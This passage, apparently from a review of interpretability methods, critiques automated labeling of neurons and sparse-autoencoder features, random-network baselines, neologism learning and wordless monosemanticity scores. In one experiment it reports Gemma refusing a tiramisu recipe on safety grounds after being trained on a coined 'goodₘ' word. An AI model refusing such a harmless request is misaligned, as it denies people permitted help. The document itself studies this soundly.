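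The Gemma SAE features, whose five descriptions agree most, scored 0.43 on average, which is below chance. Similar descriptions can therefore all be wrong in the same way. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons are easier to interpret reliably than SAE features, the opposite of what Templeton and colleagues found. Much of this conflict may come from the test's matching rule, which averages a unit's activation over a text of up to 512 tokens. A strong activation on a single word barely raises that average.

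Asking for five descriptions per unit can make a simple unit look mixed, just as asking for one can make a mixed unit look monosemantic. The clustering step produces five groups whether or not the unit's activity falls into groups, and it sorts excerpts by the topic of the whole text. A unit that fires only on the word "the" would therefore yield five clusters with five topics. The excerpts mark the words on which the unit fires, so a careful explainer could notice that the marked word is always the same. But the prompt tells the explainer not to list the marked words and to "try to find overarching concepts instead", which pushes it toward the topics.

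For the invented unit that fires on cats and dogs, the clusters might be about cat breeds, dog training, vets, animal shelters and pet food. Whether the unit counts as monosemantic then depends on how close together the embedding model places these phrases, so a second model, rather than a reader, determines whether cats and dogs count as related. Kopf and colleagues compared the measure with one person's ratings and found a high correlation, but that person was a co-author and rated six units.

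### Three explainers and three experts

Kopf and colleagues also tried smaller language models as explainers and got low-quality or generic descriptions. A low score can therefore result from a weak explainer or an incoherent unit. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system to distinguish these causes and applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

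Three models explained every feature: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The system measures how far they agree. It splits each explanation into phrases, clusters phrases with similar meanings and gives each phrase a weight of 1 divided by the number of phrases its explainer wrote. Then

cluster score = (explainers in the cluster − 1) / 2 × (sum of the weights in the cluster)

consensus = (sum of the cluster scores) / 3

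A phrase that only one explainer wrote counts for nothing, and the consensus is 1 if all three explainers contribute to every cluster.

Suppose the explainers describe the cat and dog unit as "cats, dogs", "cats, vets" and "pets". If only the two mentions of "cats" form a cluster, its score is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 and the consensus is 0.17. If the clustering step also groups "dogs" and "pets" with "cats", the cluster's score is 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 and the consensus is 0.83. The measured agreement between explainers therefore depends on which words are treated as meaning the same thing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement also can't reveal an error that all three explainers share.

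People made the diagnosis. Three researchers with experience in interpretability each spent about two hours with the system. For each feature they saw examples of text that activated it, the three explanations, the consensus clusters and the automatic scores. They assigned features to five categories:

- *Well explained*: the explanations match the pattern in the examples.
- *Missed syntax*: the examples share a surface pattern, such as a word ending, that the explanations omit.
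- *Missed context*: the examples share a topic, field or tone that the explanations omit.
- *Noisy activation*: the examples have no coherent pattern.
- *Incoherent splitting*: two features divide one concept arbitrarily.

In an example of incoherent splitting, one feature fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another fires only on "state".

Missed syntax and missed context are failures of the explainer. The other two are failures of the SAE, since no description could fix them. Each expert labeled between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended these judgments to the rest. The table gives the final totals, with the number labeled by hand in parentheses.

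| Category | Expert P1 | Expert P2 | Expert P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Missed syntax | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

Between 45 and 51 percent of the features were classed as well explained. Of the failures, 84 to 90 percent were attributed to the SAE. The explainers were at fault for only 5 to 9 percent of all features.

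This is evidence against the idea that vocabulary is the main obstacle to labeling. If explainers often failed because they lacked the right word or chose a bad one, people reading the same examples should often notice the pattern the explainers missed, but the experts seldom did. By their account, a better explainer or prompt would help with fewer than one feature in ten, while the larger group needs a different SAE.

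The main weakness of this evidence is that a judgment of "no coherent pattern" also depends on the expert's vocabulary. An expert who sees nothing in common among 20 excerpts may be looking at noise, or at a regularity that people have no word for and don't easily notice. A feature that fires on two unrelated things could also be put in this category, and Kim and colleagues say that polysemantic features may deserve a separate one. The choice of texts matters as well. A quarter of each feature's examples came from the weakest quarter of its activations, where units usually look less coherent, so using only the top examples would probably have made more features look clear.

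The classifier is also more likely to call a feature noisy when the explainers describe it badly or inconsistently, regardless of what a person would have seen in it. It never reads the texts, and makes this decision from 11 numbers per feature that summarize the automatic scores, the activations and the agreement between explainers. P1 labeled 16 features noisy by hand, and the classifier labeled the other 7,107. Of the 81 features that experts labeled by hand as either noisy or missed by the explainers, 20 (about a quarter) were missed by the explainers. After the classifier extended the labels, that share was only 10 to 16 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the system steers experts toward ambiguous features.

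Kim and colleagues tested the labels on a reference set of 233 features, using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages accuracy over the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The three experts' complete results scored between 0.37 and 0.41. Combining the three raised the score to 0.62, mostly by replacing the classifier's labels with hand-assigned ones. The experts' individual hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set favors difficult features, so the classifier probably does better on the rest. The broad finding that noise outnumbers missed patterns may still hold despite these errors, since all three experts reached it. The split between missed syntax and missed context doesn't look reliable, because P2 ended up with 17 times as many missed-syntax features as P1.

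Kim and colleagues also applied a rule that labels features from automatic scores and fixed thresholds, with no person involved. The rule marked 58 percent of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained and recognized only 10 percent as noisy, while the experts recognized 67 to 87 percent.

Some of this gap may come from a lenient cutoff, since the rule accepted features with an average score above 0.35 and random guessing would score 0.5. But some of these features may have descriptions that do predict their activity, through a regularity that an expert reading 20 excerpts missed for lack of the right concept.

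### Reading the machine's label first

The experts also read the evidence in different orders. P1 and P3 looked at a feature's examples, formed a guess and then read the explainers' phrases. P2 read the phrases first. For feature 10361, the explainers' shared phrase was "missing". P2 searched the examples for missing things, found few and marked the explanation as inadequate. Later, P2 noticed wordings such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to well explained. P2 reversed two other verdicts in the same direction.

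Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgment toward it. They recommend that such systems show people the raw examples before any machine-written label. The evidence comes from three features and one expert, and P2 may have been right. "Citation omitted" does involve something missing, but a reader without that hint might have written "legal citations", which also fits the phrase and predicts that the feature responds to different texts.

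P1 was able to resist the explainers' influence on feature 582. P1 couldn't find a concept in the examples and borrowed "careful examination of records" from the explainers, but rejected it after checking it against the examples.

Anchoring may also affect the reference set. One author and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labeled its features separately, but the author read the model's reasons before choosing the final labels. The problem is more direct in many of the human ratings used to validate earlier labelers, because raters saw a unit's images together with the proposed label and judged whether it fit. This may partly explain why CLIP-Dissect's raters were lenient even with random words.

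People can still disagree when they don't see a machine's label. The BERT annotators saw only sentences, and the average number of patterns each annotator reported per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

The opposite experiment keeps the labeler fixed and removes what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the Pythia family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate SAEs on several versions of each model:

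- the normal trained model;
- the model at the very start of training, before it had learned anything;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, except that the model keeps its learned vectors for individual tokens;
- a control, in which every token gets a fresh random vector each time it occurs, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

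Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separate trained from random networks with a single layer. The gap narrowed as the models grew. For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control was close to chance.

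The sparsity of language could explain why features of a random network can be interpretable. Any one word or topic is absent from most sentences. Suppose a token's vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of properties with few nonzero entries. A layer that multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W* produces *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions have changed, but the sparse list *z* is the same, and an SAE can still recover it. Toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may also make their inputs look sparser, but the experiments do not determine how much each effect contributes in the Pythia models.

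Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the models when they measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is zero if a feature fires on only one token. Features in the random versions usually fired on one or a few tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers were spread over more tokens, and some of them also had high scores, a combination the random networks lacked. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found more in a trained network than in a random one.

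Many labels in the random networks are roughly true. One feature fires on the word "papers", and its description is about the word "papers". Others show the explainer's habits, as in these three features from the random versions of the largest model:

| Token in the top examples | What the explainer wrote about |
|---|---|
| "Stark", as in Starkville, Tony Stark and Stark Raving Solutions | people or entities that have authority over something |
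| "Christian", as in Christian leaders and Hans Christian Andersen | proper nouns and other nouns, often related to religion or technology |
| "small" | adjectives of size, or things described by their size |

The explainer has turned single tokens into general concepts. According to the last label, the feature should also fire on "large", but it doesn't. Someone who read only these labels would think the network has a concept of authority, although its weights are random. So a label like "legal reasoning" or "ownership" on a trained model's feature isn't evidence by itself that the model has that concept.

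Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE but left the underlying network, mainly Gemma 2 2B, as trained. One version fixed the directions that the features write to at random values. Another fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, also at random values. A third let the directions move only a little from their random starting points. The explanations for these SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, so the scores alone would barely show that most of the learning was missing.

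They also trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions while accounting for about 71 percent of the variance. A feature can therefore help reconstruct the data, and perhaps have a good description, without matching any direction used to produce the data.

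Researchers still use these scores as their main measure of interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built so that only a few neurons are active at a time. GPT-4o mini described 100 of the sparse model's neurons and used the descriptions to tell texts that activate them from texts that don't. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Guessing would give 50 percent. This large difference shows that the sparse neurons are easier to describe. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the sparse model would show how much of the difference comes from sparsity alone.

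## Coining new words for what a network has learned

All the labelers described so far use existing words, even the explainers that can write any phrase. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that these words will often be wrong and that researchers should coin new ones, called *neologisms*.

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that humans and machines sort the world into different concepts. They write *H* for human concepts and *M* for a machine's. Some concepts belong only to *M*, such as whatever led AlphaGo, a Go program, to a move in 2016 that surprised the best human players. Hewitt and colleagues expect even concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection.

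Hewitt and colleagues use the "sentiment neuron" as an example. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single activation in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues don't call the label bad at first glance, but they object that researchers like finding human-like concepts in networks, and a familiar word makes it easy to assume that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment. They would call the neuron's concept "sentimentₘ", with the *m* for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

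The warning is reasonable, because explainers have readily found human concepts such as authority even in networks with random weights. But readers still get nearly all the meaning of "sentimentₘ" from the word "sentiment". An arbitrary name such as "blick" would remove both the bias and the information. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a new term is useful where existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved. By that standard, "sentimentₘ" becomes useful once someone has found texts where the neuron's activation doesn't match human readers' judgments of sentiment.

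Hewitt and colleagues also want new words to be neither too detailed nor too general. People would almost never use a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Similarly, a full record of a network's computation is too detailed to help anyone understand it. Saying that AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, will give up material for a better position is too general to predict its moves. Successful new words, such as "doomscroll", fall in between. This describes good words well, but it gives little help in deciding which of an SAE's millions of features to name, because people can tell whether a word is useful only after using it for a while.

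### Will larger models learn human concepts anyway?

Some researchers expect the gap between *M* and *H* to close by itself as models grow. The overlap has grown quickly as models went from barely writing a paragraph to writing poems and code. AlphaZero provides better evidence. It never saw a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered accurately from its activations.

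Hewitt and colleagues reply that some differences will probably persist, such as when a meaningless change to one word of a prompt completely changes a model's answer. They also argue that the gap will widen as machines surpass people, who by definition don't yet know how to do what such machines do.

Better performance doesn't require new concepts, though. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. A program that searched faster using only human concepts could still beat everyone. The evidence for convergence is also incomplete, because a search for known chess concepts can show that they are present but can't show that AlphaZero has no others, just as Network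 Dissection can't find a concept missing from its dictionary.

### Are longer descriptions enough?

People often learn something new without coining a word for it, by combining words they already have. One view is therefore that existing words are enough, and researchers only need better methods for translating a network's concepts into them. The invented cat and dog unit supports this view, since "cats or dogs" describes it exactly even though English has no single word for the pair.

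Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, though perhaps at tedious length. But they argue that communication suffers when a concept has no short word. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would talk more slowly, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

This reply is about how briefly something can be said, and leaves open whether existing words can express it. The paper's own examples also suggest a difference in brevity, since it presents the Dutch "gezelligheid" and the Korean "jeong" as words without an English equivalent, then explains each in a short English phrase. Brevity does matter for labels, since some explainers' instructions allow only a few words, and a reader can't compare hundreds of features described in a paragraph each. But the need for brevity supports a weaker conclusion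 than the title's claim that people *can't* understand AI with the words they have.

The title of Hewitt and colleagues' *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) would be literally true only if networks had concepts that no description can convey. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these "alien concepts" and says that mechanistic interpretability rests on the conjecture that networks have few or none that are vital to their behavior. If such concepts exist, a new word wouldn't make them understandable, but Hewitt and colleagues recommend new words for concepts that people can learn with some help. People may also be able to learn some concepts from examples even though nobody can describe them well.

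### Is a complete map of features enough?

Others think the real problem is a lack of rigor. If researchers had a complete list of a network's features and circuits and knew what each one did, they could trace any decision from input to output, and the names would matter little.

Hewitt and colleagues reply that this won't scale to large models, and that a complete map might not bring understanding anyway. Biologists have mapped every connection between the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* without gaining a meaningful understanding of how its nervous system works. The comparison is a little unfair, because a wiring diagram doesn't list functions and the proposed map would. A better reply is that someone has to write those functions down as labels, so a map of 34 million features requires deciding what vocabulary to use for each of 34 million labels.

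### Training a model to use a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, turned the proposal into a method. A language model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, before processing it. The method adds a token and learns an embedding for it:

1. The new token starts with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single".
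2. Researchers add a request to ordinary questions, as in "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the blank. They pair each question with an answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
3. Training adjusts only the new embedding, until the model favors the first kind of answer. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves as before whenever the new word is absent.

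They then ask the model what the word means, which they call *self-verbalization*. To test the answer, they use *plug-in evaluation*, in which they put the answer in the prompt in place of the new word and check whether the model behaves the same way.

They taught Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, seven simple concepts with 700 questions each, and tested it on 100 others. The score shows how far a word or description moves the model from its usual behavior toward that of the training answers:

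score = (measured − usual) / (training answers − usual)

A score of 100 percent matches the training answers. To produce the descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions about each new word, and a larger model condensed its answers into one instruction. Gemma also suggested the single-word synonyms.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
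| short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words' apparent advantage over the descriptions comes entirely from the concept of using "like". Without that row, the descriptions average 92 percent and the new words 90. English can express that concept too, since Hewitt and colleagues produced the training answers by telling a model to use the word "like" as much as possible, but Gemma's replies didn't lead to that instruction.

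Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with plain instructions in another model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, both methods closed about 95 percent of the gap. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 86 percent and the new word 69 percent. So for concepts that people can already put into words, existing language does about as well as new words or better.

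The new words are also harder to combine with other words than "house" is. In Gemma, words trained with one fixed request averaged 101 percent with that request, but 75 percent with differently worded requests and 52 percent when a prompt asked for two concepts. Training with sixteen phrasings raised the last two figures to 96 and 76 percent. When Park and colleagues asked Mistral for an answer that was both short and suited to children, the score for the second concept fell from 69 to 23 percent.

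One concept in the Gemma study is harder to put into words. It covers answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. English can state that criterion, but stating it doesn't reveal what such answers have in common. Gemma met the criterion 67 percent of the time with a new word, against 28 percent when its prompt contained five examples instead. This is the best evidence in the study that a coined word can express something a person couldn't easily spell out. But the self-verbalization tests covered only the seven simple concepts, so they don't show whether Gemma could have explained this one.

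### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, it gave an invented etymology, Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and a list of synonyms that included "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase reduced the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they change a model's behavior as the new word does, but people see no apparent relation between the two.

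There is little evidence that models share the private vocabulary the name suggests. "Text", another of Gemma's synonyms for the same word, cut its answers to 17.7 sentences, nearly as much as "lack" did, while "record" had no effect. Ordinary words can also have effects that don't match their meaning. For example, asking Gemma for a "detailed" answer made its answers slightly shorter than usual. The test therefore measures how a word changes answers in one particular request, which can differ from what the word means to the model elsewhere.

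Some of the odd synonyms probably come from the word whose embedding was the new token's starting point. The token for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The token for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Training seems to have changed what these tokens do without fully changing the synonyms Gemma gives for them. Training tokens for the same concept from several different starting words would show which synonyms belong to the concept.

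Long descriptions can also pass the test without being correct. The training answers for the "wrong answers" concept were factually wrong or seriously flawed. The description that scored 127 percent calls for a random word or string of characters, or a refusal to engage with the question. Such replies count as wrong, but the description would mislead a reader about what the word had been trained to mean.

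Park and colleagues found that Mistral, when asked to describe its word for child-friendly answers, produced the invented words "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. The researchers suspect that the model was trying and failing to write the new token, rather than trying to name a concept.

### Chess concepts without names

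In neologism learning, researchers usually decide what the new word should mean. Schut and colleagues worked in the other direction, looking for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have. They represented a concept as a vector *v* in AlphaZero's activations. At each chess position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers one. The method compares the activations along that line, *z*⁺, with those along a worse line, *z*⁻, and finds

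the *v* with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. The vector therefore captures something that the better plan has more of at every step.

The next test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. It kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones. Another test removed 27.1 percent of the rest, because their vectors weren't consistently easier to rebuild from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games.

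Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards, and all four improved. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

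Schut and colleagues treat this as a proof of concept because so few people took part. They note that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. To rule this out for the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they ran no such comparison for the grandmasters.

The grandmasters saw no names or descriptions of the concepts. Schut and colleagues say that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them, and that a truly novel one may need a new term. They roughly describe one concept as maneuvers that take pieces across the whole board. For another, they say it isn't immediately clear what the example positions have in common.

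This supports the idea that people can learn a concept from a network even when the concept's discoverers can't describe it well. But it also shows that learning the concept didn't require a new word. A name would be useful afterwards, when two grandmasters wanted to discuss the concept without setting up the board.

### Words a child never heard

In other cases, people have a word for what a network has learned, but that word never appeared in its training data. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, studied a model trained on about 600,000 video frames from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, paired with what adults said to the child. They labeled its units using CLIP-Dissect and a list of 30,427 words. Some units got labels, such as "rug", that never occurred in that speech.

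To check the labels, Ke and colleagues showed the model four pictures and took the one that most activated the "rug" unit as its choice for "rug". For words missing from the speech, this method was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A second model, trained on the same child's video without any speech, scored 78 percent, so networks can learn to tell rugs from other objects without the word.

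The labels still come from the word list and from CLIP. The 77 percent covers only the objects for which the labeler found a unit, which are slightly less than half of the 200 kinds in the picture collection. The labeler also found units for about 28 percent of the kinds in a version of the model with random weights, so a matching label alone is weak evidence. A unit that prefers flat, patterned rectangles could also pick out the rug among three other objects on white backgrounds. The test shows that "rug" is a useful label, but not that the unit's concept matches the meaning of the English word.

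### What a name leaves open

Hewitt and colleagues separate the problem of referring to a new concept from the problem of understanding it, and they claim that a neologism solves only the first. For a single unit, a number already solves the first problem, because "neuron 239" refers to exactly one neuron. A new word such as "blick" would be more useful than the number only if people knew which inputs make the unit fire, and they would need examples or a description to learn that.

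In their own experiment, the researchers had Gemma score several of its answers to each question, then trained a new word, "goodₘ", on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and an "extremely not goodₘ" response, Gemma refused on safety grounds. The refusal reflected Gemma's scoring, since refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. But the researchers learned this by reading the answers and scores, and the name "goodₘ" would have fit equally well if Gemma had scored long recipes lowest instead.

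Training on a mixture of flattering answers and answers about bridges would probably also produce a usable word, so a coined word doesn't show that there is one concept behind it.

A new word can be useful even if nobody can say what it means. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a new token on questions about an unwanted trait, uses it as the entire system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) during later training, and removes it before deployment. Hewitt and colleagues count a neologism as a success if it lets people communicate something useful, which includes controlling the model, so a token like this can qualify.

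## Whether a unit's content can be fixed apart from a vocabulary

Inventing a word for a unit doesn't establish what the unit responds to. Some researchers have tried to determine this while relying on words as little as possible. They generate images from a label and record how the unit responds, or they skip labels and measure the similarity of the images that activate the unit most strongly.

### Testing a label on generated images

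Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, present a test that works on labels from any labeler. It has three steps:

1. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, draws 50 pictures from the label.
2. The network under study processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually validation images from the collection it learned from. The test records the unit's average activation on each picture.
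3. Two scores compare the two sets of activations.

AUC = the share of all pairs (one control photograph, one generated picture) in which the generated picture activates the unit more

MAD = (average activation on generated pictures − average on control photographs) / standard deviation on control photographs

An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Describe-and-Dissect uses generated pictures to choose among its own candidate labels, whereas CoSy uses them to compare labelers.

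Kopf and colleagues checked the test on output units of four ImageNet classifiers, where the class name is the right label. The right names averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on 50 hidden units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. INVERT picks the class in an annotated image collection that the unit's activation best separates from everything else. The table gives the average AUC.

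| Network | Learned from | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

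Kopf and colleagues warn that INVERT may have an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. On MAD, CLIP-Dissect beat INVERT in five of the six networks. In a separate test on ResNet-18, all the labelers did worse in the lower layers.

MILAN's poor results are partly due to its vocabulary. It often produced labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. Kopf and colleagues reply that this difficulty also counts against the labels, since a good label should be easy for people to understand. But "white areas" is easy to understand, and for some units in early layers it is probably correct. INVERT's labels were the names of annotated classes, and CLIP-Dissect's word list included such names, so both had plenty of labels that a generator can draw well. CoSy's results therefore still depend on the vocabulary, and the test adds a requirement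 that the words name something a generator can draw.

CoSy can expose a label that is too broad, but it can also score a label that leaves out half of what a unit responds to as highly as the complete one. The invented unit that fires on cats and dogs but not on rabbits shows this when its 1,000 images are the control set. Pictures generated from "cat" activate the unit more than the 900 images it doesn't fire on, and no more than the 100 it does, so "cat" gets an AUC of 0.9. "Dog" and "cat or dog" get the same score. "Pet" falls to 0.6 if a third of the generated pets are rabbits.

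### Scoring units without words

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, avoid labels. They start from an earlier experiment in which people see some images that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then guess which of two new images activates it more. Testing 767 units this way cost at least $12,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already automated a version of the experiment, using the similarity between a new image and the closest of the nine images that activate the unit most.

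The *machine interpretability score* replaces the participant with DreamSim, a model that rates how alike two images are. Let *E*⁺ be the strongly activating examples, *E*⁻ the weakly activating ones, and *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ the two new images. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between an image and a set of examples. The probability of a correct guess is

*p* = σ(α · ([*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)]))

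where σ turns any number into a probability and α controls how confident the guesses are. The score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks, and 0.5 is chance.

Zimmermann and colleagues set α using 5 percent of the units that people had already rated. The score's correlation with the human results was 0.80 for single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. They also used the score to predict which units in two networks people would find easiest and hardest, and 236 new participants did best on the first group and worst on the second. They scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models without participants. Models that classify ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower average scores (a correlation of −0.54).

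A unit can score high without being monosemantic. Suppose a unit's strong examples are half cats and half suspension bridges, its weak examples show other things, and the new image is a cat. If the cat has a similarity of 0.8 to other cats and 0.2 to everything else, its average similarity is 0.5 to the strong examples and 0.2 to the weak ones, so the guess is still right. A pure cat unit would score higher, because the gap would be 0.6 instead of 0.3. An untrained ResNet-50 also scores above chance, probably because many of its units respond to color.

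Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure monosemanticity more directly. Their *monosemanticity score* is an average of the similarities between pairs of images, which gives more weight to pairs that both activate the unit:

MS = Σ *ã*ₙ *ã*ₘ *s*ₙₘ / Σ *ã*ₙ *ã*ₘ

Here *s*ₙₘ is the similarity of images *n* and *m* according to an image model. The activation *ã* is scaled so that the unit's weakest activation across the images is 0 and its strongest is 1. Both sums run over all pairs of different images.

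One study compared the neurons of a CLIP model with SAE features trained on the same layers. It scored each unit by the similarity of the images that activate it, measured with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. No neuron scored above about 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1. In a user study, 71 people saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority chose the higher-scoring unit in 79 percent of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was barely above chance when the two scores were nearly equal and above 90 percent when they were far apart.

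The original neurons' scores probably depend less on the neurons themselves than it seems. They averaged 0.0135 in every layer, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, so hundreds of different neurons got almost the same score. A neuron that is somewhat active on every image gives a typical image a weight of about 0.5 on this scale and its top image a weight of 1. The weighted average then covers almost the whole collection, and the score is roughly the similarity of two randomly chosen photographs. SAE features are zero on most images, so their average covers only the images that activate them. Some of the gap between neurons and features therefore comes from how often each kind of unit is active.

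This may also explain why the two wordless measures disagree. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the original units of a layer with two kinds of SAE and found no systematic difference. Their score uses only the most extreme images, so being weakly active everywhere doesn't lower a unit's score. However, the two studies used different networks and SAEs, so we would need to compute both scores on the same units to see how much the formula matters.

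### Whether the similarity model is a vocabulary

When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP instead of DINOv2, the average score of the original neurons rose from 0.01 to 0.48. The averages for SAE features also rose, to between 0.52 and 0.63. A monosemanticity score of 0.4 would thus be excellent with DINOv2 but worse than that of random photographs with CLIP. The order of the units changes much less, since the two versions matched human judgments about equally often.

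A similarity model has no vocabulary that could lack a word, but it can still fail to capture what a set of images has in common. The unit that Mu and Andreas described as a detector of vertical rails fires on cradles, buses and fire escapes. A model that learned to group photographs by the objects in them would probably rate these images as dissimilar, and the unit would look polysemantic. DreamSim was fine-tuned on people's judgments of which images are alike, so it probably fails to capture some of the same regularities that people miss.

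The similarity model also affects how broad a concept can be and still count as a single concept. Pach and colleagues trained an SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with features in five nested groups whose sizes matched the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. Features in the smallest group scored 0.06 on average, and those in the largest group, which were mostly more specialized, scored 0.24. A unit that fired on every bird and nothing else would be a perfect bird detector, but it would score lower than a unit for one species of heron, because birds look less alike than herons do.

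Average similarity can also hide distinct concepts. If half of a unit's top images show cats and half show bridges, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them, the average is about 0.5. A unit whose images all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another gets the same score, though only the first unit has two clear concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) has separate measures for "clarity", how easy it is to see a common theme in the examples, and "polysemanticity", whether the examples have several distinct meanings. Both still depend on a model that turns examples into vectors. Wordless measures don't need a labeler's names, but someone still has to choose what counts as alike, and that choice affects which units look monosemantic.

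### The disjunction problem

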